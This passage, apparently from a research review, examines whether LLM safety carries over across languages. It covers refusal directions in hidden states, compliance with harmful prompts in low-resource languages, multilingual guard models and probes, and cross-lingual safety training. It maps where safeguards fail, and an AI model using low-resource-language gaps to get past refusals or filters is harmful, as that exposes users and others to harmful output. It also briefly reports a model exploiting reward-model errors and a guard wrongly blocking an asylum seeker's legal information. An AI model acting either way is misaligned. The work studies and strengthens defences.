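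The larger problem is the choice of harmless texts, which Oppong and colleagues took from a different source for almost every language. The English texts come from a collection of safe prompts, the Twi texts from an English–Twi translation corpus, and the rest from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction collection. Each language's direction therefore includes whatever distinguishes the Do-Not-Answer questions from that language's harmless texts. These differences have nothing to do with harm and are unlikely to match across languages, so they would lower the cosine even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. They might also explain the negative cosines, which would otherwise mean that the model represents harmful Amharic or Swahili prompts as more harmless than ordinary text.

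Oppong and colleagues conclude that models encode the harmful concepts but do not route them to the mechanism for refusal. Their main support for the first half is that, within each language, the vectors for literal and localised prompts have a cosine of 0.95 to 0.996. That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both vectors subtract the same average:

r_lit = μ(L) − μ(S)

r_loc = μ(C) − μ(S)

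L is the set of literal prompts, C the localised prompts and S the harmless texts in the same language. Anything that distinguishes both sets of prompts from the harmless texts appears in both vectors. Suppose this common part has length 10, and each vector also has a separate part of length 2, at right angles to the common part and to the other vector's separate part. The vectors are then (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), and their cosine is 100/104, or 0.96. So the cosine can fall in the reported range even when the parts specific to each version are unrelated.

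Averages also don't depend on how the prompts are paired, so shuffling the localised prompts would leave μ(C) and the cosine unchanged. The result therefore cannot show that a model represents a literal prompt and its localised version as the same request. The two versions also often share most of their words. In one Swahili example, the only change is from one word for "fake" to another. A model that encoded little more than the words and the language could still give a cosine near 1.

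The answers suggest that the models often understood poorly. Native speakers rated all the models as weaker in the four languages than in English and found a lot of repetition, corrupted Amharic script and switching between languages. Qwen2.5 replied in French to one Twi question, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Oppong and colleagues describe Mistral's answer to a Swahili request as fluent and compliant, and cite it as evidence of understanding without refusal. But in their note on that example, they write that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the localised one.

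Oppong and colleagues also estimate that models had only about a 1% chance of producing any standard refusal phrase, averaged over the four languages. This figure is hard to interpret, because a model that repeats the question or answers in the wrong language also produces no standard refusal. They acknowledge this, and describe their evidence as correlational. Their strongest evidence is that Llama, the model with the high R for Swahili, also refused relatively well in Swahili, which suggests, though from only one case, that R measures something real.

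### Poor comprehension as a rival explanation

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested comprehension separately from refusal. They gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages and asked them to summarise each request's goal in English and label its intent. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but between 10.0% and 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The six larger or commercial models recovered between 60.1% and 94.7%.

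The smaller models include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and nearly all the evidence about refusal directions comes from models of this size. Poor comprehension is therefore a plausible explanation for what happens in Twi or Bashkir, though Nawal and colleagues did not test those languages.

They also used another language model to check whether each answer that a judge had labelled not harmful was a real refusal. In the small models, 70.1% of these answers to English requests were refusals, compared with 43.6% for Swahili and 27.3% for Igbo. Most of the rest misunderstood the request, made no sense or failed in some other way. In the larger open models and the commercial ones, most of these answers were refusals in every language.

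A model that misunderstands a request is less dangerous than one that understands it and complies. Nawal and colleagues compared how often the small models gave harmful answers to the same requests in English and in the four low-resource languages, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. When a model understood the low-resource version, harmful answers were about as common as in English (71.0%, against 67.9% in English). When it didn't understand, harmful answers were less common than in English (53.7%, against 63.8% in English). All these rates are high because they cover only cases in which the model had already agreed to fetch a web page that helped with the harmful task.

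This affects how to read the compliance rates above, since Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance. The 92% for Tajik may include many confused, useless answers. For Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24.7%, but the rate of successful attacks, her stricter measure, was 16%.

The commercial models provide better evidence that a model can understand a request without refusing it. They recovered the goals of most requests, yet the rate of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the four low-resource languages and 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi. These rates cover only requests for which a model fetched the page, so the requests differ somewhat between languages. But the increase remained when Nawal and colleagues compared only requests that a model had accepted in both languages.

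### Harm represented without refusal

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for such failures in hidden states. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the three models from the 14-language compliance table. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so their refusals weren't random.

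That average hides some cases in which harmful and harmless requests were refused at similar rates. Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused harmless requests slightly more often (5.4%) than harmful ones (4.4%).

Aziz and colleagues then computed one direction v from the ten high-resource languages together. They call it a harmfulness direction, but it uses the same formula as r, scaled to length 1. Each request with hidden state h gets the score h·v. They used the AUC to measure how well these scores rank requests. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

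The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above 0.5 in all of them, including several where the model rarely refused. However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse in English. The silhouette score does not detect this kind of shift. Adding v to the hidden states restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although this required larger amounts of v than in high-resource languages.

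Given these results, the models probably have some representation of harm in these languages. But they may not use the information that these scores pick up. Adding v shows that a strong signal along this direction leads to refusal in Swahili, though the weak signal that occurs naturally may not. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different collections, so the AUC may partly reflect topic. This is less of a concern for Gemma, because classifiers built from the same kind of hidden state in Gemma also worked well on two other sets of test prompts.

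The title is stronger than the findings, because the cause of failure differed between models. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on hidden states, added v whenever it flagged a request as harmful, and looked at the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse:

| Model | Classifier had missed the harm | Classifier had flagged the harm, but the model still did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
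| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

Qwen fits the title best. Gemma's remaining failures look more like unrecognised harm, though a better classifier might have caught some of them.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds an even sharper split between harm and refusal in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its specialised parts. At layer 11, the harm directions for different Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with English. But the change in hidden states that accompanies refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer (absolute cosine at most 0.10), and it grew much larger in the late layers. If that holds for other models, languages could share a representation of harm while refusal still depended on a separate step that works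 less well in some languages.

The harm signal in that model was fairly weak. Average scores for harmful and harmless requests differed by at most 0.95 standard deviations. At that gap, a harmful request would outscore a harmless one about 75% of the time, if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 also faded before the output, whereas adding v restored refusals in the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested. The link from harm to refusal may therefore depend on the model's design.

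### Why the studies disagree

The studies range from near-universal refusal directions to almost no transfer from English, but they differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Models | Low-resource languages | Harmless texts | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Several, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | Yoruba | Same English set, translated | Chosen by effect on refusal |
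| Ivanova | Qwen2.5 14B | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik, Yoruba | Same English set, translated | 30, chosen for English |
| Oppong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Different sources by language | 16 |
| Aziz and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | Same English set, translated | 10, 15 and 20, chosen by effect on refusal |

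The last two studies in the table both tested Qwen2.5 7B in Amharic and Swahili, which makes them the most useful comparison. For the literal prompts, Oppong and colleagues found R of about −1% in both languages, so harmful texts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests usually scored higher. The two studies used adjacent layers (16 and 15), so differences in model, language or layer can't explain much of the disagreement.

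Differences in the data are the most likely cause, particularly the unmatched harmless texts in the study by Oppong and colleagues. The harmful prompts differ too. PolyRefuse consists largely of blunt harmful instructions, while Do-Not-Answer also contains milder questions, such as asking the model to prescribe antidepressants. Blunt instructions probably produce a stronger harm signal, so results may be worse than those from PolyRefuse when people phrase harmful requests less openly. The direction v also comes from ten languages rather than English alone, but this should matter less if refusal directions in those languages are roughly parallel.

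For Yoruba, the model seems to matter more than the procedure. Wang and colleagues found that the Yoruba and English directions were roughly parallel. Ivanova followed almost the same procedure with a larger model and found that they diverged substantially. Refusal in the larger model may develop at different layers in different languages.

The behavioural results also depend on the judge. WildGuard, applied to answers translated into English, classified Gemma 2 9B as complying with 56.6% of harmful Yoruba requests. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that Gemma failed to refuse 33.4%. The WildGuard and GPT-4o-mini figures were 74.0% and 56.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 82.9% and 79.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels by hand, and 92.5% matched the human labels. However, GPT-4o-mini tended to mislabel other answers as refusals, so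 their failure rates are probably somewhat low.

None of these studies checks, for the same prompt, whether the model understood the request, whether its hidden states mark the request as harmful, and whether it refused. Testing all three, with native speakers writing harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, could distinguish poor comprehension from a failure to refuse. So far, there is moderate evidence that models represent harm in partly similar ways in languages such as Swahili and Amharic, but much weaker evidence that this leads to refusal. For Bashkir, Tajik and Twi, even a shared representation of harm remains uncertain.

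## Whether detectors trained in English work in other languages

The fourth premise is that a safety tool fitted in English acts on what the languages share. This can be only partly true of a detector. Even if it ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in every language, a cutoff that suits English may make it flag far too many or too few requests in another language.

A developer who wants to detect harmful text in Tajik can translate it into English and classify the translation, train a guard model on several languages, or fit a probe on the chat model's hidden states. These designs differ in cost and in how they fail, but each needs a cutoff score for flagging text as harmful.

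### Ranking and threshold

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a safe English request was at (1,0) and an unsafe one was at (1,2). Their translations were at (5,0) and (5,2). Suppose a detector adds the two coordinates and flags any total above 2. The last two columns show the results after subtracting each language's average, (1,1) for English and (5,1) for the second language. The subtraction lowers the average English total from 2 to 0, so the cutoff also moves from 2 to 0.

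| Request | Total | Flagged above 2? | Centred total | Flagged above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, safe | 1 | No | −1 | No |
| English, unsafe | 3 | Yes | +1 | Yes |
| Second language, safe | 5 | Yes | −1 | No |
| Second language, unsafe | 7 | Yes | +1 | Yes |

Without centring, the detector classifies the English requests correctly but flags everything in the second language, though it still scores the unsafe request higher than the safe one. Centring fixes this without any labels, but only if the two languages' averages come from a similar mix of harmful and harmless text. Ordinary chat messages are nearly all harmless, so their average in the second language would be close to (5,0). Harmless messages would then score about 0, at the cutoff, and the detector would flag many of them.

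Researchers often report AUROC, another name for the AUC in the previous section. It depends only on the order of the scores, so in the example it is 1 in each language, where the unsafe request scores higher than the safe one. Pooling the languages lowers it to 0.75, because the safe request in the second language (5) scores higher than the unsafe one in English (3). A pooled AUROC can therefore show a shift between languages that doesn't appear in the AUROC for each language.

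A detector can have the same AUROC in another language and still make many more errors at the English cutoff. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, harmful requests score 3 points higher than harmless ones on average, and the English cutoff is halfway between the two averages. In English, the detector misses 7% of harmful requests and flags 7% of harmless ones. If every score is 1.5 points higher in another language, the detector misses almost no harmful requests but flags half of the harmless ones. If every score is 1.5 points lower, it misses half of the harmful requests. AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift in low-resource languages.

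False alarms matter because most messages are harmless. If 10 of every 10,000 messages are harmful, a detector that flags half of the harmless ones blocks nearly 5,000 of them. One might be a question about the safe dose of a medicine, from someone who reads only the language they wrote in. A developer can measure the false alarm rate using only harmless messages, which are easier to collect than harmful ones, and adjust the cutoff until the detector flags, say, 5% of them. But this test doesn't measure how many harmful messages the detector misses.

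### Translating into English first

In this design, software identifies the language of a message, a translation system turns it into English, and an English guard model screens the translation. The chat model's answer goes through the same steps before the user sees it. Because the guard's input is always in English, its usual cutoff should roughly apply, and the design doesn't depend on shared representations in the guard or the chat model. Each exchange requires two translations in addition to running the guard.

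A good translation seems to preserve harmfulness. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated English safety data into 16 languages and had three annotators label the original and translated versions of 50 items per language. The majority labels for the two versions agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.94 and was lowest for Japanese, at 0.76. Annotators agreed much less with each other about what was harmful (0.46), which limits how well any detector can match the labels.

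A translation system can fail almost completely on a language it does not support. Kumar and colleagues had two systems translate 1,725 English prompts and used GPT-4o to grade the results. NLLB produced 69 bad translations into Hindi, while TowerInstruct, which does not support Hindi, produced 1,691. NLLB's bad translations into Spanish rose from 68 for prompts to 441 for model answers, possibly because the answers were longer. A safety filter needs translations into English, which may fail at different rates, but an unsupported language could cause the same problem there.

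A fluent translation can still hide harm by making the text milder. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, told their translation models not to soften harmful text. Messages that mix languages or use an unusual script can also cause errors because the software may misidentify the language before translation begins. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that work on existing multilingual guards does not directly study Bangla mixed with English.

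### Guard models trained on several languages

A multilingual guard classifies text in its original language. Its developers usually translate labelled English examples, keep the labels and train a language model on all the versions. PolyGuard was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including translations and real conversations. Most of the work comes before deployment, but a chat service still has to run a second model on every message.

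The most direct test of the fourth premise is how an English-trained guard does in other languages. WildGuard learned from English data only. The Qwen Team compared it with multilingual guards in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), using RTP-LX, a collection of prompts labelled for toxicity. The scores are F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged items that are really unsafe and R is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. The table multiplies F1 by 100. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the cutoff.

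| Guard model | English | French | Korean | Indonesian | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 74.8 | 52.9 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 68.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

WildGuard has the highest English score in the table but nearly fails in Arabic, a language with plenty of available text. The multilingual guards' scores drop much less. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard have similarly low scores in Indonesian, although only Qwen3Guard was trained on it, so the Indonesian items may be harder or labeled differently.

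The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model, which labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe, so switching modes changes only the cutoff. The gap between English and the 30 other languages is 8 points in strict mode and 31 in loose mode. Qwen3Guard evidently labels much of the toxic text in those languages controversial, so a good part of the gap comes from where the cutoff is set. This also affects well-resourced languages such as Japanese, which falls from 91.3 in strict mode to 53.9 in loose mode.

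*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) similarly attributes guards' weaker performance outside English to a decision boundary that was never trained in other languages, rather than to an inability to reason across languages. The Qwen3Guard results fit this account, although weaker comprehension could also lead a guard to put toxic text in the middle category.

Neither Qwen3Guard mode works best on every test. In a comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard 8B averages 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, whereas strict mode did better on RTP-LX. The Qwen Team's averages use the better mode for each test, but a chat service could not know in advance which mode would suit its users. In the same comparison, WildGuard scores 78.0 in Arabic, a little below its 82.2 in English, so the size of an English-trained guard's language gap depends heavily on the test. The smallest YuFeng-XGuard model scores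 87.6 in English and 85.6 in Arabic but does worst in Russian (79.0), so performance depends on more than the amount of text in a language.

Kumar and colleagues found another large gap between English and other languages on a test built from Aegis, a set of labelled safety prompts. MD-Judge, a guard built on English-centred data, scored 83.0 in English but only 42.5 on translations. PolyGuard's score fell only from 87.9 to 83.0, and it scored 85.1 on prompts that mixed languages.

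### CREST: training in 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra tried to avoid training on every language. They translated a set of harmful prompts into the 100 languages covered by XLM-R, the small encoder that Veitsman and colleagues also used. They averaged XLM-R's hidden states for each language and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. One cluster included Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, and another included Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala.

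They then chose one or two better-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them. They used this data to train the whole encoder, with a classifier on top, to label text as safe or unsafe. Languages with nearby averages have similar shifts, so training on one or two from each cluster may teach the classifier where the cutoff should be for their neighbours.

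The table gives F1 scores for the larger version (560 million weights) in English and in the 11 low-resource languages that Bansal and Mishra left out of the safety training. XLM-R had already learned from ordinary text in all of them. The third column averages the scores on the four test sets, out of six, that contain only unsafe prompts.

| Language | All six sets | Unsafe prompts only | JBB-Behaviors | Aegis 2.0 |
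|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 88.7 | 78.1 | 85.2 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 89.8 | 74.4 | 84.4 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 90.2 | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 88.7 | 77.9 | 83.7 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 89.5 | 73.4 | 82.6 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 90.0 | 68.6 | 79.8 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 87.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 87.2 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 88.4 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
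| Pashto | 83.7 | 86.9 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 85.9 | 74.4 | 78.0 |

CREST's average score in every language is within four points of its English average, but false alarms don't lower its scores on test sets that contain only unsafe prompts. A detector that flags everything scores 100 on those sets. CREST scores higher in Thai than in English on them, but on JBB-Behaviors and Aegis 2.0, which also contain harmless prompts, its Thai scores are 9 and 5 points lower than its English ones. Most likely, it catches about as much harm in Thai but wrongly flags more harmless text. The Hausa scores follow much the same pattern. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a detector that flagged every request would score 66.7, barely below CREST's 68.6 in Thai.

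Bansal and Mishra also tested whether the clusters matter. A version trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 on six languages from the Hindi cluster, while one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. On six languages from the Chinese cluster, the Chinese version scored less than a point higher than the Hindi one. Training on both languages raised both averages above 87 but lowered the JBB-Behaviors scores by 2.5 and 3.4 points. This again suggests that some of the improvement came from flagging more inputs overall, whether or not they were harmful.

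The results for individual languages support the idea that training on one language can make up for missing labelled data in another. The Hindi version scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly better than a version trained on Sindhi (85.6). For Assamese, training on the language itself was slightly better (84.7 against 83.9). However, the training data and all of these tests use machine translation. The larger version of CREST scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful prompts about local sensitivities that were not produced by translation, which corresponds to catching about 40% of them.

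### Probes on the chat model's hidden states

A probe needs no translation and no second language model, because it reads hidden states that the chat model computes anyway. The choice of layer matters, because the language component of a hidden state can be much larger than the harm component. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer with the highest U-Score, which is the average cosine similarity between translations minus that between non-matching pairs. Wu, Yu and colleagues also measured this gap. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average U-Score over 53 languages was highest at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues averaged the hidden states at that layer over all tokens in a prompt and trained a small neural network on the averages. They trained it on 2,800 English examples and translations into 28 other languages, so OMNIGuard does not test a probe trained only on English.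 The table shows the share of prompts that OMNIGuard and three guard models classified correctly.

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% |
| OMNIGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% |

OMNIGuard loses less than 3 points in low-resource languages, while PolyGuard loses 15. The fourth premise predicts this smaller loss for a tool that reads a shared layer, as OMNIGuard does. But part of OMNIGuard's advantage may come from being trained on languages that PolyGuard wasn't, such as Maori and Javanese.

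OMNIGuard may also score well just because it flags more text. Several of the tests contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flags more prompts gets higher accuracy. On Thai and Ukrainian toxicity sets that include harmless posts, PolyGuard is slightly more accurate than OMNIGuard, at about 70% to 69% in Thai and 76% to 73% in Ukrainian. Verma and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC or false alarm rates, so readers can't tell from their results whether OMNIGuard is good at ranking harmful text above harmless text or just has a low threshold for flagging.

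The evidence on layers is clearer. On four toxicity sets, a classifier using layer 57 averaged 73.4%, against 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer. This fits the finding that representations diverge again towards the output. But the comparison includes only three other layers, so it does not show that the U-Score finds the best one.

Probes also add little computing time. On one set of prompts, OMNIGuard added 0.04 seconds, while the fastest guard model took 4.85 seconds and PolyGuard took 410. But a probe needs access to the model's hidden states, so a small organisation that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot build one. *BanglaVeilGuard* also raises this obstacle.

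A probe depends on how well the chat model understands the language. OMNIGuard's accuracy was generally higher in languages where Llama was better at classifying sentiment. Nawal and colleagues found that a model that doesn't understand a request is also less likely to give a harmful answer, which may limit the danger of this weakness. A separate guard model could fail more dangerously, by misunderstanding a Tajik request that the chat model understands well.

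### A humanitarian test in English and Farsi

In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai tested three guard models that let developers write their own safety policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small first answered questions for asylum seekers in 30 scenarios, each written in both English and Farsi. One scenario asked whether an asylum seeker must unlock their phone for the authorities in Croatia. The guards judged each answer against English and Farsi versions of the same policy, and an annotator fluent in both languages also scored the answers.

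FlowJudge, one of the guards, scores answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). The table gives average scores, with FlowJudge using the English policy.

| Chat model | Annotator, English answers | Annotator, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

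The annotator found every chat model's Farsi answers worse than its English ones, but FlowJudge gave the Farsi answers higher scores for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A service that blocked answers below a fixed FlowJudge score would probably let more bad answers through in Farsi.

A guardrail's judgment should not depend on the language of the policy, since the two versions mean the same thing. But changing the language moved Glider's score, which runs from 0 to 4, by at least 2 points in 78 of 180 cases. FlowJudge's score moved that far in only 3 cases, though *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* warns that this may reflect general leniency. GPT-5-nano, which gave only pass or fail verdicts, switched between them in about 27 of 180 cases.

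GPT-5-nano also rejected Gemini's Farsi answer to the Croatian question, on the grounds that it explained how to evade law enforcement, although the annotator had passed all 30 of Gemini's Farsi answers. A false alarm like this could deprive an asylum seeker of legal information. The test is small, with one annotator and a single run for FlowJudge and Glider, so some of the changes may be due to chance. But Farsi has far more text than most low-resource languages, and there is little reason to expect these guards to be more reliable in Tajik.

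### Claimed and measured languages

Developers claim support for many more languages than they test. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Even this short list is a poor guide to performance, because in the *YuFeng-XGuard* comparison Llama Guard 3 scores 80.0 in Arabic, which is not on the list, and 66.9 in English.

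| Detector | Languages claimed | Languages with results from its developers |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 on its own benchmark |
| CREST | 100 | 27 on its six main test sets: 13 from training and 14 others |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 40 for prompts, 17 for answers |
| OMNIGuard | 53 | 53, of which 24 were not in its training data |

Kumar and colleagues say that PolyGuard does not extend to low-resource languages. Of the 40 languages counted for Qwen3Guard, 30 are reported only as a single average, which could hide very low scores in some of them. The best-measured low-resource languages are the 11 in the CREST table, followed by those in OMNIGuard's tests, such as Amharic, Zulu and Lao. The evidence for both groups comes largely from translated English prompts. The published results cited here include no separate score for any of the four detectors in Yoruba, Tajik, Bashkir or Twi, the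 languages in which the evidence for a shared representation of harm is also weakest.

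## Whether safety training carries over from English

Unlike a detector, safety training changes weights that the chat model uses for every language. Changes made with English examples therefore also apply when the model processes Tajik, though they may not have the same effect.

### What the languages have to share

Take a single weight matrix W that turns a hidden state h into an output Wh, and suppose that adding a vector u to this output makes the model more likely to refuse. One training step uses a harmful English request with hidden state h₊ and a harmless one with hidden state h₋. The step pushes the output towards u for the harmful request and away from u for the harmless one, which changes the matrix by

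ΔW = η u (h₊ − h₋)ᵀ

where η is a small step size. When the model later processes a Tajik request with hidden state h′, its output changes by

ΔW h′ = η [(h₊ − h₋)·h′] u

The term in square brackets is the Tajik request's score along the English harm direction, much like a probe's score. Training pushes the request towards refusal only if this score is positive. In the earlier two-dimensional example, h₊ − h₋ is (0,2), so the unsafe request at (5,2) scores 4, the same as its English version, and the training carries over fully. If all the second language's points were 2 units lower, the unsafe request would score 0 and the training step would have no effect on it.

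This is only a rough guide, because real training involves many layers and steps and changes the hidden states. But it does show that safety training can carry over only if harmful requests in the new language have a component along the direction that the training used, and if u leads to refusal in that language too.

### Training against toxic text

Both kinds of sharing appear in an early success with toxic text rather than refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in a pair more probable relative to the other. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and tested the trained models on toxic prompts in 17 languages, including Spanish, German, Czech, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Chinese and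 Indonesian.

Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of the larger models' weights, and suspect that this is why those models improved less. The text also became somewhat less fluent.

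To find out why English training worked in other languages, the researchers examined mGPT's feed-forward neurons. Each neuron has an input vector, which determines what activates it, and an output vector, which it adds to the hidden state when active. Using an English toxicity probe, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words and were active on toxic prompts. The same neurons responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and some promoted related words in several languages at once. Turning down these 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO in English had also made them less active in every language.

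Safety training in English reduced toxicity more in languages whose representations matched English more closely. Li and colleagues measured how often a sentence could be matched to its English translation using hidden states, and this correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and had the least text in mGPT's training data. The study includes no low-resource languages because the toxicity scorer did not support any. If the trend continues in languages with even less training text, English training would reduce toxicity less in them.

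### Preference data and reward models

Developers also use preference training to improve answers in general. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested how well this training transfers across languages. They trained Aya 23 8B, a model that supports 23 languages, on 50,000 prompts, either all in English or divided equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model in the supported languages missing from the preference data, such as Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

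The study compared DPO with RLOO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a separate reward model scores them. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Preference data | Method | Trained model's answer better | Original model's answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

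Training on English data alone helped a little in other languages. Spreading the same number of prompts over five languages helped much more, at least with RLOO. A developer who wants training to carry over to Swahili might do better with a few varied languages than with more English. But these results concern answer quality, not safety, and Aya 23 had already learned all the languages tested from ordinary text.

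Reward models may also transfer between languages. For summarisation and dialogue, *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model from one language to train a model in another, and this sometimes worked better than using a reward model in the target language. Hong, Lee and colleagues tested safety as well in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024). They trained reward models on 86,000 preference pairs in English, or on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. In all eight comparisons, covering four languages and two base models, the English-trained reward model was better at choosing the safer answer in the target language than the one trained on translations, by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

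Hong and colleagues attribute this to the base model's representations, which English training disturbs least. The translations may also have been worse training data than the English originals. But on ordinary chat questions in Chinese, the English-trained reward models were 11 and 14 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones.

A reward model has an easier task than a detector. In the usual design, the probability that answer y₁ is better than answer y₂ to prompt x is

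P(y₁ better than y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward model's score and σ converts any number into a probability. If every Korean answer scores 3 points lower than its English version, the difference stays the same. The shift that can ruin a detector's cutoff therefore does no harm here, and English reward models could work in languages where English detectors fail.

None of these tests of reward models included a low-resource language, and Dang and colleagues suspect that reward models are weaker in those languages. When they trained a model with RLOO on 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages, its performance declined after half a pass through the data. They suggest that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. More languages and prompts may have made those errors easier to find.

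### From toxic text to refusal

Refusal seems to transfer less well. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly, even to Chinese. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that English-only training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer was better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that safety training mainly helps languages well represented in a model's original training text.

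One possible reason for the difference is that a language's weak connection to the shared neurons affects toxicity and refusal differently. If Korean text barely activates a neuron that promotes toxic words, training cannot suppress it much further, but the neuron also adds little toxicity in Korean. When a refusal mechanism barely activates, however, the model answers by default.

### LASA

LASA, or Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, tries to make refusal carry over by tying it to a middle layer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, first look for the layer at which hidden states group by meaning more than by language. They translate a set of queries into several languages and compute two silhouette scores at each layer. For S_meaning, each group contains all the translations of one query. For S_language, each group contains all the queries in one language. They then choose

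L* = argmax over l of [S_meaning(l) − S_language(l)]

This layer is near the middle, as the three-phase account predicts, at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The formula would return some layer even for a model in which sentences never group by meaning, so its result alone is not evidence of convergence. But when Yang and colleagues projected Llama's hidden states onto two dimensions, the middle layers showed one cluster of harmful requests in English and Swahili and another of harmless requests. In the early and late layers, the two languages were separate.

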